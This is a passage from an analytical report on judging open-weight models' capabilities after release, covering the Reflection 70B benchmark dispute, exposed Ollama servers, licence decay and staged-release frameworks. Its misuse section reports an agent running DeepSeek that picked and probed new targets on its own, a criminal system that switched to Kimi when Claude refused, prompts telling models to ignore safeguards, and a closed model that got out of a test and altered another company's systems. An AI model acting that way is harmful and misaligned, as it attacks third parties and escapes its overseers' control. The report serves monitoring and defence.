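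On 10 September Shumer apologised, saying he had got ahead of himself. Sahil Chaudhary, the founder of Glaive AI, admitted that he had not yet been able to reproduce the scores he had given Shumer. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) reports that, nearly a month later, Chaudhary attributed much of the discrepancy to a bug in the evaluation code. The bug mishandled responses from an external API and inflated scores on two mathematics tests, MATH and GSM8K.

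| Benchmark | Claimed in September | Chaudhary's corrected score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 79.7% | 70.8% | −8.9 |
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 95.2% | −4.0 |
| IFEval | 90.1% | 87.6% | −2.5 |
| HumanEval | 91.0% | 89.0% | −2.0 |
| GPQA | 55.3% | 55.6% | +0.3 |
| MMLU | 89.9% | 90.9% | +1.0 |

Chaudhary released the weights, training data and code, and denied that the API had ever used Claude. One skeptical Reddit user pointed out that he'd had a month to train a new model that would reproduce the suspicious answers. The corrected scores also came from Chaudhary himself, so they needed independent checking as much as the original ones did.

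Testers caught this quickly because they could compare the public weights with the parent model. Shumer's claim to have a better private version only drew attention to how it differed from the public one. If he had offered the model only through an API, testers could still have questioned the scores but would have struggled to find out what produced them.

The episode also damaged trust in later reports. When leafspark asked a volunteer who repackages models to convert the re-released Reflection 70B, the volunteer refused, writing that "the benefit of the doubt is long gone". The refusal was understandable, but it left people with one fewer way to try the new files.

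### Too much claimed, or too little

Shumer overstated what his model could do. A developer who wrongly reports that a model can't do something understates its abilities, and users are less able to prove this kind of error.

A developer who advertises a high score has a strong incentive to publish the method that produced it. If several competent testers follow that method and get much lower scores, the claim becomes doubtful. But a user who reports that an old model can write working exploits may withhold the method because the capability is dangerous. If five others then try and fail, their failures count against the report only if they used the same method.

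Reflection 70B also attracted unusual attention because its maker had claimed the top spot. Hosting companies set it up for their customers, and one of them, Hyperbolic Labs, spent days trying to find the supposed errors. Older models get far less attention, so the speed of the Reflection case was unusual.

### What users test and what they leave alone

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) gives the best picture of what people do with open models, using data from OpenRouter. From mid-2025, role-play accounted for about 52% of open-model tokens there, and programming for 15% to 20%. Chinese open models had a more technical mix, with role-play at about 33% and programming and technology together at 39%.

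These are shares of text, not of users. Programming prompts are three to four times as long as general-purpose ones, so programming's share of requests is probably smaller still. An automatic classifier assigned the categories by reading up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. The sample was about 0.25% of prompts from customers who had agreed to this in exchange for a discount, and someone researching a weapon would be unlikely to accept that offer. Aubakirova and colleagues list no category for biology or security among their main examples, so an attempt to write an exploit would probably count as programming. They also leave the miscellaneous category out of most of their analyses.

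The data also exclude private copies, whose users may well have different interests. But there is no reason to think many of these users are running careful tests of pathogen design.

The mix of users strongly affects which capabilities get reported. If n people each have an independent chance p of finding an undocumented capability, recognising it and reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. As an invented example, suppose that 2,000 people use a model for coding, five use it for serious biology, and p is 1% for both groups. Someone will almost certainly report an unexpected coding ability, but the chance of a report about an unexpected biology ability is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. With the 5% false-alarm rate in the earlier worked example, a year without biology reports would then provide almost no evidence that the model lacks such an ability.

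The figure for p is also generous, because a programmer can test code by running it, but a hobbyist who asks for a laboratory protocol has no safe way to check whether it is right.

Leaked and imitated test questions can make a model appear more capable than it is. Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, argued after the Reflection launch that gaming MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval was easy enough to be student homework. According to The Decoder's summary of his argument, a developer can train on paraphrased questions or on newly generated ones that resemble the test, or spend more computing power on each answer. Extra computing power shows something the model can do, so it is a legitimate way to test a claim that the model lacks an ability. Training on near-copies of the questions may teach the model little beyond the test.

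Checks for leakage also don't catch every error in benchmark scores. Shumer's team had used a tool to look for overlap between the training data and the benchmarks, and Chaudhary later reported no significant overlap, but their scores were still wrong because of the evaluation code. Hugging Face acknowledges that its community scores will not stop developers from training on test sets, though the scores make it easier to see who reported what.

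Fan instead recommended Arena's blind votes and private benchmarks, which are harder to prepare for. But InfoQ quotes one user who complained that sites like Arena had "ruined model development" by rewarding the wrong thing. Neither recommendation helps much with dangerous capabilities, because voters judge whatever visitors choose to ask.

People who find a dangerous capability may say nothing, either to keep the advantage or to keep the method from others. Researchers may also fear legal trouble. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories promise not to retaliate against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. The evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication for up to 30 business days, or longer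 in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. That exception is sensible, but the public may therefore wait longest for the findings that matter most to an inability claim.

### Grading a report

Someone who monitors a popular model will see far more reports than they can check. Four questions sort them reasonably well:

- **Does the report name the exact files and version?** A hash is best. A model's name is not enough, since uploaders replace files under the same name.
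- **Does it give the prompt and settings?** These include the scaffold, the number of attempts and any limits on time or tokens.
- **Have others reproduced it?** They should be people with no stake in the result, working from the files and not from the reporter's own service.
- **Does it compare the model with its unmodified base?** If the base does equally well, the ability was already there and nobody needs the fine-tune to use it. If only the fine-tune succeeds, the training may have added the ability or brought it out.

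Artificial Analysis's follow-up on Reflection 70B is a good test case. Most people on Hugging Face would have seen it second-hand, relayed by Enigrand in *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*, a discussion on the model's page. The follow-up contains three findings, which deserve different grades.

| Finding | Files and version | Prompt and settings | Reproduced by others | Compared with base |
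|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first release did worse than Llama 3.1 70B | Partly: the release, with no hash | No | Yes: other testers also missed the claimed scores | Yes |
| The private API did well, but less well than claimed | No | No | Impossible without the files | No |
| A later release did much worse than the private API | Partly: a version name | No | None cited | No |

The finding about the first release warranted an immediate follow-up test. The result from the private API was the most impressive of the three but has the lowest grade, because nobody outside could tell what had produced it. If a user claims a dangerous result from their own service, a monitor should ask for the model files and run them on a machine with no internet connection, which rules out hidden help from a stronger model.

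The reposted text also lost information. It cuts off the web address of the newest files and omits the prompts, although Artificial Analysis had also tried the system prompt that supposedly unlocked the high scores. One participant in the discussion asked why people were posting articles instead of running the model themselves. A monitor should go back to the original tester before dismissing such a report for missing details.

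### Using reports as leads

User reports are most useful as an early sign that people are getting more out of a model than its developer did. If several users report that a new scaffold has sharply improved an old model's coding, it may also improve the model's hacking, so a tester has good reason to rerun the hacking tasks with it. Hugging Face makes community scores available through an API, so a developer could check daily for new results on its model and on models declared as derivatives of it.

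Such jumps are hard to see on older benchmarks. Hugging Face reports that leading models score above 91% on MMLU and above 94% on GSM8K, which leaves little room for a better method to raise scores. Harder tests and long coding tasks leave more room. General-ability rankings also help in choosing which models to watch. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* (2026) uses Artificial Analysis's index this way and places gpt-oss-120b slightly behind MiniMax M2, a Chinese model. That ranking doesn't directly show whether either model could help with a cyberattack.

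A lack of reports is stronger evidence that a model lacks some skills than others. If thousands of people use a model for programming and none reports that it can complete long software projects, it probably can't do so with the tools they have. But a monitor should expect few or no reports of biology skills whether or not the model has them.

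## Evidence of use: exposed servers, hosted traffic and misuse cases

Most people who use an open-weight model never post about it, but some leave traces on publicly accessible servers, in hosting companies' logs or among the files investigators find after an attack.

### Servers that answer strangers

Ollama, a program that installs a model with one command, runs as a small server on the user's computer. By default it accepts requests only from that computer. If the user changes one setting, it accepts requests from anyone on the internet, often without a password, and a stranger can then list the models it holds.

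*Silent Brothers* describes a search for such servers by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, which scans the public internet. Over 293 days they recorded 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a little over 30% were in China. Far fewer were running on any one day. The scan picked up 36% of the hosts only once, and about 23,000 persistent ones produced most of the observations. The total may also count some machines twice, because home internet addresses change from time to time.

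Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families, in that order, whichever way SentinelLABS weighted the count. Llama ranked first even though no Llama model remained in OpenRouter's monthly top ten by August 2025. People who run models themselves seem to keep old ones longer than paying customers do. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the compressed formats that SentinelLABS recorded stored each weight in four bits. Like download counts, the scan is therefore most informative about small models.

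The servers' settings are more useful to a monitor. About 48% of the servers advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software. An evaluator who tested one of these models only by chatting with it would have missed this use.

SentinelLABS also found at least 201 hosts with standard "uncensored" prompts, which are standing instructions that tell the model to ignore its safeguards. That is about one host in 870, but it doesn't measure the share of servers running safety-removed models, because a model already trained not to refuse needs no such prompt and SentinelLABS could see only the prompts that servers revealed. Comparing the model names that the servers list with the 10a Labs census would give a better estimate, at least for variants that keep their usual names.

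A scan also can't show what anyone asked a model to do, or who was asking. SentinelLABS points out that criminals can run their work on a stranger's open server for free while the owner pays for the electricity. The scan could not classify the network type for 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method, so tracing the owner may be difficult too.

If the user leaves Ollama's default setting unchanged, the server does not respond to outside requests, so a scanner cannot distinguish it from a computer with no model. Censys' *Ollama Drama* describes a scanner that looks for Ollama over HTTP, the protocol that web pages use, so it also depends on the server replying. Someone planning an attack can therefore avoid this kind of search without any skill, by keeping the default setting.

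Private use sometimes comes to light. Genians, a South Korean security company, reports signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, has used and experimented with locally run language models. Secondary accounts can lose the distinction between local and hosted models. OECD's *North Korean Hacking Group Uses AI Tools to Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives GPT-4 as an example of the models involved, but GPT-4 is a hosted model that outsiders can't run on their own machines.

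### What hosting companies know

A company that hosts open-weight models for customers has access to the prompts, the answers and the account behind them, which a scan of exposed servers does not provide. Little of this becomes public. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes, and Aubakirova and colleagues sorted a sample of its prompts by topic, but neither source distinguishes an attack on a bank from ordinary programming. A count, by model, of the accounts that hosts close for hacking would be far more useful for monitoring an inability claim.

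Information about misuse tends to come out when an outside investigation prompts it. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced a Chinese-speaking hacker who was running attacks with DeepSeek and had also tried American models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused some of the hacker's requests and that it had already disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 reports no similar response from DeepSeek, although the hacker had connected directly to DeepSeek's API. DeepSeek may have acted without saying so, and an American security company probably has better contacts at OpenAI than at DeepSeek.

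The same hacker set up a coding tool to use GLM-5, Kimi and MiniMax models through one address on Alibaba's cloud service. Unit 42 found only two sessions with this tool. Alibaba would hold any logs of them, not the companies that trained the models.

In a campaign against South Korean banks, the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a proxy or reseller, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*. When requests come through a reseller, the host sees the reseller's account and a mixture of its customers' prompts. The host can cut off everyone who buys through the reseller or try to identify the attacker from the content of the requests, which is much harder than closing an account.

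### What criminals offer each other

*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues, looked for safety-removed models in the places where people sell and discuss them. Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 such models using a graph that linked 17,104 language models to each other and to their training data. They labelled a small set by hand and used machine learning to spread the labels along the links. They then checked 84 of the identified models at random, and all were uncensored. By the rule of three, up to about 3.6% of the total, or some 410 models, could still be wrong.

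Lin and colleagues' definition matters more than this error because it covers any model without proper safeguards, including base models that never had any. Their most downloaded example, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a base model with more than 19 million downloads. It had no safety training to remove, so its popularity is poor evidence of demand for models that people have altered.

To find out who uses these models, Lin and colleagues searched seven directories of AI tools and identified 188 web applications, of which 52 ran on uncensored models. The services included erotic role-play, uncensored chat, hacking help and malicious code. Muah.AI, one of the 52, reportedly has over 14,000 active users, many of whom pay $19.99 a month. Lin and colleagues also found 229 applications on GitHub, an earlier and smaller count than 10a Labs's.

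A study of three underground forums found only 32 relevant listings, mostly for role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members gave newcomers scripts and instructions for building cheap replacements for WormGPT and FraudGPT, chatbots sold to criminals. These posts are good evidence that criminals want such models and know how to set them up, but much weaker evidence that the models work as advertised, since sellers have reason to exaggerate and buyers seldom publish reviews.

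For an inability claim, the study is most useful as a guide to what to test. If a forum post recommends a particular model for writing malware, a tester can add that model to the variants to test. The posts also show which scaffolds malicious users are using, which evaluators may not have tried.

### Investigations that name a model

Security companies have started to name the models that attackers use. The hacker whom Unit 42 traced ran DeepSeek inside Hermes Agent, an open-source framework that lets a model work through a task by itself, and sent it orders over Telegram. In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent looked for servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84, identified one vulnerable version and failed to break in. The agent then looked for a better target, and Unit 42 found no further instructions from the hacker telling it to do so. It chose n8n, a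 program for automating office work that had 25,209 exposed copies in China. It sampled about 100 of them, probed about 40 and found three with vulnerable versions, but the attack needed a publicly accessible form and all the forms required a login.

Unit 42 knows this because the agent, while carrying out a command sent over Telegram, started a file server in the hacker's home directory. The server exposed the settings, access keys, target lists and session logs to the internet.

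Even for this one hacker, the record of AI use is incomplete, because they had switched off conversation storage in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Unit 42 recovered no Codex logs. The hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems, in operations that Unit 42 describes as manual. Codex had full access to the directories where the hacker developed exploits. Unit 42 calls the overlap between those directories and the successful campaigns notable, but cannot verify that Codex helped. The recovered logs link DeepSeek to the attacks that failed, but cannot show whether a closed model contributed to those that worked.

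The attacks on South Korean banks did more damage, with breaches affecting 25,000 people at Shinhan Bank and 40,000 at Yegaram Savings Bank, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*. The security company CrowdStrike linked the attacks to an internet address that hosted a copy of ARTEX, an open-source tool from China that uses language models to test networks for weaknesses. That copy's settings listed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the main model. Files on a second server showed that the attacker had also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in sessions with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. In one session, the attacker asked for help with a CV and supplied personal details.

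An outsider who found only ARTEX could not have identified the model, because the tool also works with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. World Journal's *南韓銀行接連遭駭 中國AI開源工具疑遭駭客濫用* reports that the South Korean security company AhnLab found about 600 addresses hosting ARTEX but warned against assuming they were all used in attacks, since security professionals also run the tool.

The other cases have the same weakness for precision about the model:

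| Case | Open-weight models named | Where the name came from |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-speaking hacker (Unit 42) | DeepSeek, no version given | Session logs and settings on an accidental file server |
| South Korean banks (CrowdStrike) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 | ARTEX settings and Claude Code histories in open directories |
| Government and financial systems in four countries (Hunt.io) | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Scripts and logs in an open directory |
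| CyberCartel, Latin America (Straiker) | Kimi, no version given | Straiker's analysis of the group's system |

*Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, describes the third case. Gurucul's *Suspected Chinese Operators Target Government and Financial Systems in Four Countries* (2026) gives the version number. A name such as "Kimi" covers several generations of weights, so the name alone isn't enough to settle a claim about any one of them.

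The fourth case needs the most caution. The security startup Straiker says that CyberCartel used Claude, Grok and Kimi against more than 400 financial targets. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* mentions details stolen from over 400 institutions, but DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı* reports that Straiker gave no firm number of institutions that the group broke into. Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) says that the accusations and the extent of the damage need independent corroboration.

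If Straiker is right about how it worked, the system used Kimi as a substitute when Claude or another model refused, and used attack code that the group had written in advance if Kimi refused too. This is some evidence about which requests Kimi would comply with, but hardly evidence that it could do anything the other models could not.

### Who gets caught

At least three of the four investigations depended on files that an attacker had left open to the internet, so careful attackers are missing from the record, probably in large numbers. In an invented example, if 100 groups used a model for attacks, 20 of them careless and 80 careful, and investigators caught 30% of the careless groups and 1% of the careful ones, they would find an average of six careless groups and 0.8 careful ones. Careless groups would then make up 88% of known cases but only 20% of all cases.

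In the two cases where it is clear or probable how the attackers reached the model, they also used a hosted service. Most attackers may prefer hosted models because the larger open-weight ones need expensive hardware. It is equally possible that investigators rarely find the people who run private copies, and four cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

If an attacker uses a model through its developer's own API to hack into a bank, and the API serves the published version, the case refutes any claim that the weights can't do this at all. But it is poor evidence that publishing the weights added any risk, because the attacker didn't need them to be public.

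### October 2026

In October 2026, security teams disclosed so many serious software flaws that some experts called the month Black October. The best known were two in the programming language PHP. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* estimates that about 70% of websites use PHP. Its maintainers issued fixes on 21 October, and Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, later detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in a single update. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*, Google's figures show that monthly disclosures have more than doubled since the start of the year.

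The PHP flaws were apparently found with models from OpenAI and Google rather than with GLM-5.3, whose weights had come out at the end of August. Sundararajan's *Black October* says two groups discovered them, the AI company Calif with OpenAI's models and Google's security company Wiz with in-house models. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) also credits models from Google and OpenAI, but warns that open-weight models could be quite helpful in exploiting such flaws. Many of Microsoft's 1,400 fixes apparently came from work with Claude.

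The credits are a biased sample, because companies with closed models have good reason to advertise what their models find. As of June, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,596 flaws it had reported across 281 projects, according to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. Researchers working with downloaded weights have no such company to keep a tally, and criminals don't want their findings counted. The disclosures therefore neither implicate open-weight models nor rule them out.

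Counting flaws is further complicated because several people often find the same one. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a bug in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. If each of ten other people has a 20% chance (an invented figure) of finding a flaw in the same period, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Proof that an attacker used a particular model to find the flaw would then be weak evidence that it would have gone unfound without the model, since someone else would probably have found it.

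### Lambert's question

A few weeks before Black October, Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He expected more cyber incidents, but an acceleration rather than a sudden jump in risk. By his account, GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos and its weights had been public for over a month, yet he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that people who warned of severe harm from current open-weight models had made a falsifiable prediction and were likely to be proved wrong.

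Lambert (2026) returned to the argument on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He still largely stands by it, but he is nervous about it and says he is not a cybersecurity expert. He concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also gives more credit to those in AI safety who predicted a period of instability without predicting disaster.

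Lambert's original argument relied too heavily on a month without reported misuse. Attackers need time to adopt a model and investigators need time to find them. Given the probabilities of detection, even a year without reports may barely change the odds. On 7 October, about 40 days after the weights came out, CrowdStrike named GLM-5.3 in the Korean attacks, which had begun only in late September. But Lambert's claim was about the scale of harm, and a hacker's use of GLM-5.3 as a secondary model against a group of banks does not refute it. His critics would need evidence of more damage than earlier tools could have caused.

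Lambert also discusses an exploit that Epoch AI, a research organisation, built with GLM-5.3. It was a website that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. He fairly points out that an attacker still has to lure people to the site, so finding an exploit is only one step towards causing harm. Many inability claims, however, concern only that step. If a developer had claimed that GLM-5.3 could not help build a working browser exploit, Epoch's demonstration would refute the claim once others had reproduced it, even if nobody had been harmed.

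### Showing that a model contributed

The evidence that a particular released model contributed to an attack comes in several strengths:

| Evidence | What it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks rise after the release | The timing fits | Closed models came out over the same months |
| The attacker's settings name the model | The attacker meant to use it | It may have done little, or a reseller may have supplied another model under that name |
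| Logs show the model solving the step that let the attacker in | The model did that part of the work | The version may differ from the published weights |
| Testers repeat the step on the published weights | The weights have the capability | Another available tool might have done as well |
| Testers repeat it with the attacker's alternatives, and they fail | The model added something | The attacker might have found human help |

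The Korean case reaches the second row and part of the third. The attacker mainly used ARTEX to find weaknesses and break into services, and ARTEX's main model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But Punto Informatico's *Hacker usa l'AI per attaccare le banche, ma Claude lo tradisce* reports that the files don't show which parts of the intrusions ran autonomously. Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's intelligence work on attackers, thinks the hacker had fairly limited skills and probably couldn't have carried out the campaign without AI. That is close to the kind of help that an inability claim rules out, but it is one expert's judgement about AI in general, and the hacker had at least four models available.

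The case also shows why a benchmark score is a poor substitute for evidence of use. In Anthropic's published tests, V4.1 Flash did not take full control of a target program in any of 100 tasks, yet attackers were using it against banks at about the time the result appeared. Both can be true because a service for loan brokers and a support system for employees' phones may have had much weaker defences than the programs in the benchmark. The benchmark was the wrong proxy for whether the model could help an amateur rob a bank's customers.

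CrowdStrike's files could settle that question if they contain the prompts and tool settings from a successful intrusion. Testers could build a copy of the breached system and see whether the published weights, run with ARTEX, can break in. If the claim was about novices, a novice would run the test. A verified success would refute the claim, even after months with little reported misuse. But this evidence would come late. CAISI's test results for GLM-5.3 were public about 20 days after the weights, while the first of these cases to name the model took twice as long to appear and came after the thefts.

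## What developers, hubs and governments can do after an alarm

Nobody can recall published weights, so an alarm about an open-weight model is useful only if it changes something else, such as how easily new users can get the files, which software flaws defenders fix first, or what the developer publishes next.

The harm an alarm prevents depends on how much harm is still to come and how much of it the response can stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would cause harm evenly over two years and that a response stops 30% of whatever remains. An alarm on day 60 then prevents 27.5% of the total, and an alarm on day 20 prevents 29.2%. If the response were twice as strong, an alarm on day 60 would prevent 55%. Under these assumptions, doubling the strength of the response prevents far more harm than raising the alarm 40 days earlier. Speed matters more if the harm comes early, as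 it may with hacking, where attackers do best before companies have patched their software.

### Removing the files

A hub can delete a model's files at any time, but people disagree about how much that achieves. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which a US ban can reach. He also quotes an opposing view from AI reporter Tony Peng, who says weights spread around the world within minutes of publication, so a ban would stop only legitimate American users.

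Whether restricting access to a released model still works depends largely on the model's size. Copies of a model that runs on a laptop remain on private disks and in other people's accounts, so deleting the original mostly inconveniences new users. GLM-5.3 is so large that few people own hardware that can run it. If cloud companies refused to serve it, many would-be users would lose access, though a state or a rich criminal group would not. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

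Takedowns also tend to come late. By the time CrowdStrike named GLM-5.3 in the Korean bank attacks, the weights had been public for almost as long as people typically stay engaged with an open model. A takedown then would probably have missed most of the early downloads.

Deleting a repository can also remove evidence, including the model card and the discussions in which users reported what the model could do. A hub could keep these as a public record along with the file's hash. It could use the hash to block exact re-uploads, but changing a single weight would get round the block.

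### Enforcing licences

Developers can use a licence to forbid harmful uses of a model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 17.8% of models have custom licences with use restrictions, such as Meta's Llama licence, and that Google's Gemma models, another 3.4%, have a separate use policy. Standard open-source licences are poorly suited to such restrictions. Apache 2.0, for example, grants rights too broad to allow limits on downstream use.

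Licence restrictions are useful only if people who use a model's derivatives can tell that they apply. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, studied this on 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories collected in October 2025. They used metadata and model cards to find 1,033,781 links between parent models and derivatives, and wrote a program to flag licences that restrict harmful uses. On a checked sample of 200 licences, 96% of the program's flags were correct, and it found 91% of the restricted licences. They then traced the 133,812 descendants of 1,916 restricted models that had no parent of their own, for up to ten generations.

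The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 generations. Xu and colleagues also measured how often public evidence was enough to determine a descendant's licence status.

| Generations from the original model | Descendants with enough evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 to 4 | Above 50% in some generations only |
| 6 | 26% |
| 7 | 9% |

With a cut-off of 20%, the "governance horizon" is seven generations. That figure understates the problem. Derivatives are most numerous in the first few generations, and 62% of direct derivatives already lack sufficient evidence. The measure also counts a model as auditable if its permissive licence contradicts its parent's restrictions, because the contradiction is visible. Derivatives whose uploaders conceal the parent are missing from the data.

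Many uploaders leave the licence out, but some replace it. Laufer and colleagues found models under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence with derivatives under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to sell copies. Merging may make this slightly more common. Xu and colleagues found permissive licences on 6.6% of merged models with a mix of restricted and unrestricted parents, compared with 4.5% of those whose classifiable parents were all restricted. Differences in the models' ages may explain part of the gap.

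To test whether openness itself was the cause, they tracked strict copyleft licences, which require derived works to keep the same terms, through PyPI, the main library of Python software. On an index from 0 (permissive) to 1 (strict), the average licence score fell from 1.00 to 0.42 in two steps and then levelled off between 0.30 and 0.42. Software packages have machine-readable lists of their dependencies, while a fine-tuned model carries no record of its parent's terms unless the uploader adds one. This difference is a plausible explanation, but the comparison is loose because the two measures differ.

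Xu and colleagues also simulated rules that a hub could impose. If the hub copied restrictions down from parent models, the horizon did not change when the hub applied the rule to less than half of the models with missing licence information. At 75%, it ranged from seven generations to more than 30, depending on which models the hub reached. Many models have no ancestor with clear terms to copy. It worked better to require every uploader to declare a licence and to treat a model as restricted when no ancestor's terms were available. The average horizon then reached 7.3 generations at 25% enforcement and 19.8 at 75%. Part of this gain comes from the default, which gives a model definite terms that may be wrong.

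A licence will not deter someone already willing to commit a serious crime, but it can give a hub or hosting company grounds to act. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face staff removed a fine-tuned model of Xi Jinping singing. They cited the licence of a project the model was built on and said that people were clearly using the model for political purposes. The case shows that a hub can enforce a project's licence against models built on it, though it concerned political content rather than a dangerous capability. Hugging Face also redacted the record of the removal request, and partly restored it only after journalists reported on the research.

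### Warning defenders

In its announcement of GLM-5.3, Z.AI points to a public register of software flaws. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a company blog post, the register listed 2,436 findings on 18 August 2026, 1,097 of them critical or high severity. Of the total, 53 were public and 2,383 were under embargo, which normally gives maintainers time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. The register doesn't show how many flaws GLM-5.3 found, because several security groups contributed, including Clouditera Security, which submitted 56% of the findings.

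A register like this warns defenders without giving attackers the details. But Z.AI published the weights about ten days after that count, when many of the flaws were probably still unfixed. Anyone with a copy could then have used GLM-5.3 to search for the same flaws.

Tests of closed models can give an earlier warning. In 2024, NTIA, the telecommunications policy agency in the US Commerce Department, used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between leading closed models gaining a capability and open-weight models matching it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that this runway is four to seven months for hacking. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and those results prompted international warnings. GLM-5.3's weights came out about four months later. The April results were much more useful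 than any test of GLM-5.3 to companies that needed to patch their systems, because those companies still had time to act.

Some defences work whichever model an attacker uses, even a private copy that leaves no trace, so nobody has to identify the model first. Companies can patch software sooner and get better at detecting attacks in progress. For biology, Tse and colleagues mention requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check the sequences customers order. NTIA suggests restricting physical materials if models help people make dangerous objects.

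### Changing the next release

On the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI confirms that it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. It also claims that GLM-5.3 more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. Z.AI calls this capability "emergent" and says it grew faster than expected. Axios reported that the company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, so only the speed of the improvement can have been a surprise. The base model already had this potential when Z.AI released GLM-5.2, although outsiders would have needed a comparable training recipe and budget to develop it.

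Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI co-wrote, recommend testing the affected components again after a material change in training data, post-training methods, design, tool use or form of release. GLM-5.3 would clearly have met that condition. Their framework sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer publishes the weights. The remaining risk has to be broadly acceptable for modified versions too, including maliciously fine-tuned ones.
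- **Yellow:** the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access or by offering an API while it evaluates a release of the weights.
- **Red:** the developer suspends or postpones the release.

If a model moves into the red zone after its weights are public, Tse and colleagues say that mitigation has to shift to "ecosystem-level responses". They see identity checks and monitoring of use, by hubs and companies that deploy the model, as the main remaining controls. But they don't say who would reclassify the model or what a hub should do next. This is the biggest gap in the framework, because the developer has the least control when a model turns out to be dangerous after release.

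To detect such a case, they rely on indirect signals such as abuse of comparable hosted models, public derivatives and shared warnings. Abuse of hosted models is a useful guide to what unsophisticated criminals attempt, but shared warnings depend on someone noticing an incident first.

They also cite Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* as acknowledging that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped. MacCarthy wrote in August 2026 that Meta intended to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, after the closed Muse Spark 1.1 had got out of a misconfigured test and altered another company's systems.

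Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower their capability thresholds for open-weight models should be. They also recommend lighter evaluation for releases well below the most capable closed models. That saves effort, but as those closed models improve, a release that trails them can still be more capable than anything defenders faced a year earlier. They partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether small increases in risk have added up.

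### Thinking Machines' staged release

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026, proposes widening access in steps. Defenders get early access to the model to find and patch weaknesses. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune it to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers can study its internals. The public gets monitored access before the weights are released, so the company can look for patterns of misuse while it can still revoke accounts. The company doesn't automatically publish the weights after these steps, and a model it holds back may become safer to release as defences improve.

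Thinking Machines recommends hosted fine-tuning as one of the stages, and it has a commercial interest in the plan because it sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker. The safety argument for that stage is still sound. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that an attacker can also strip safety training through a hosted service, but there the provider can detect the attempt and revoke access.

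The company reports that it assessed its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, by running internal tests, having four outside organisations test Inkling before release, and fine-tuning both models to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. That conclusion depends on how dangerous the existing models are. The fine-tuning aimed to remove refusals, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss in biology and hacking, so the company's fine-tuning is a weaker test of what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

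Thinking Machines says it has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, what should stop a release, or how to measure whether the outside world is ready. Without those rules, a company under commercial pressure could move through the stages on schedule regardless of what it found.

### What governments ask for

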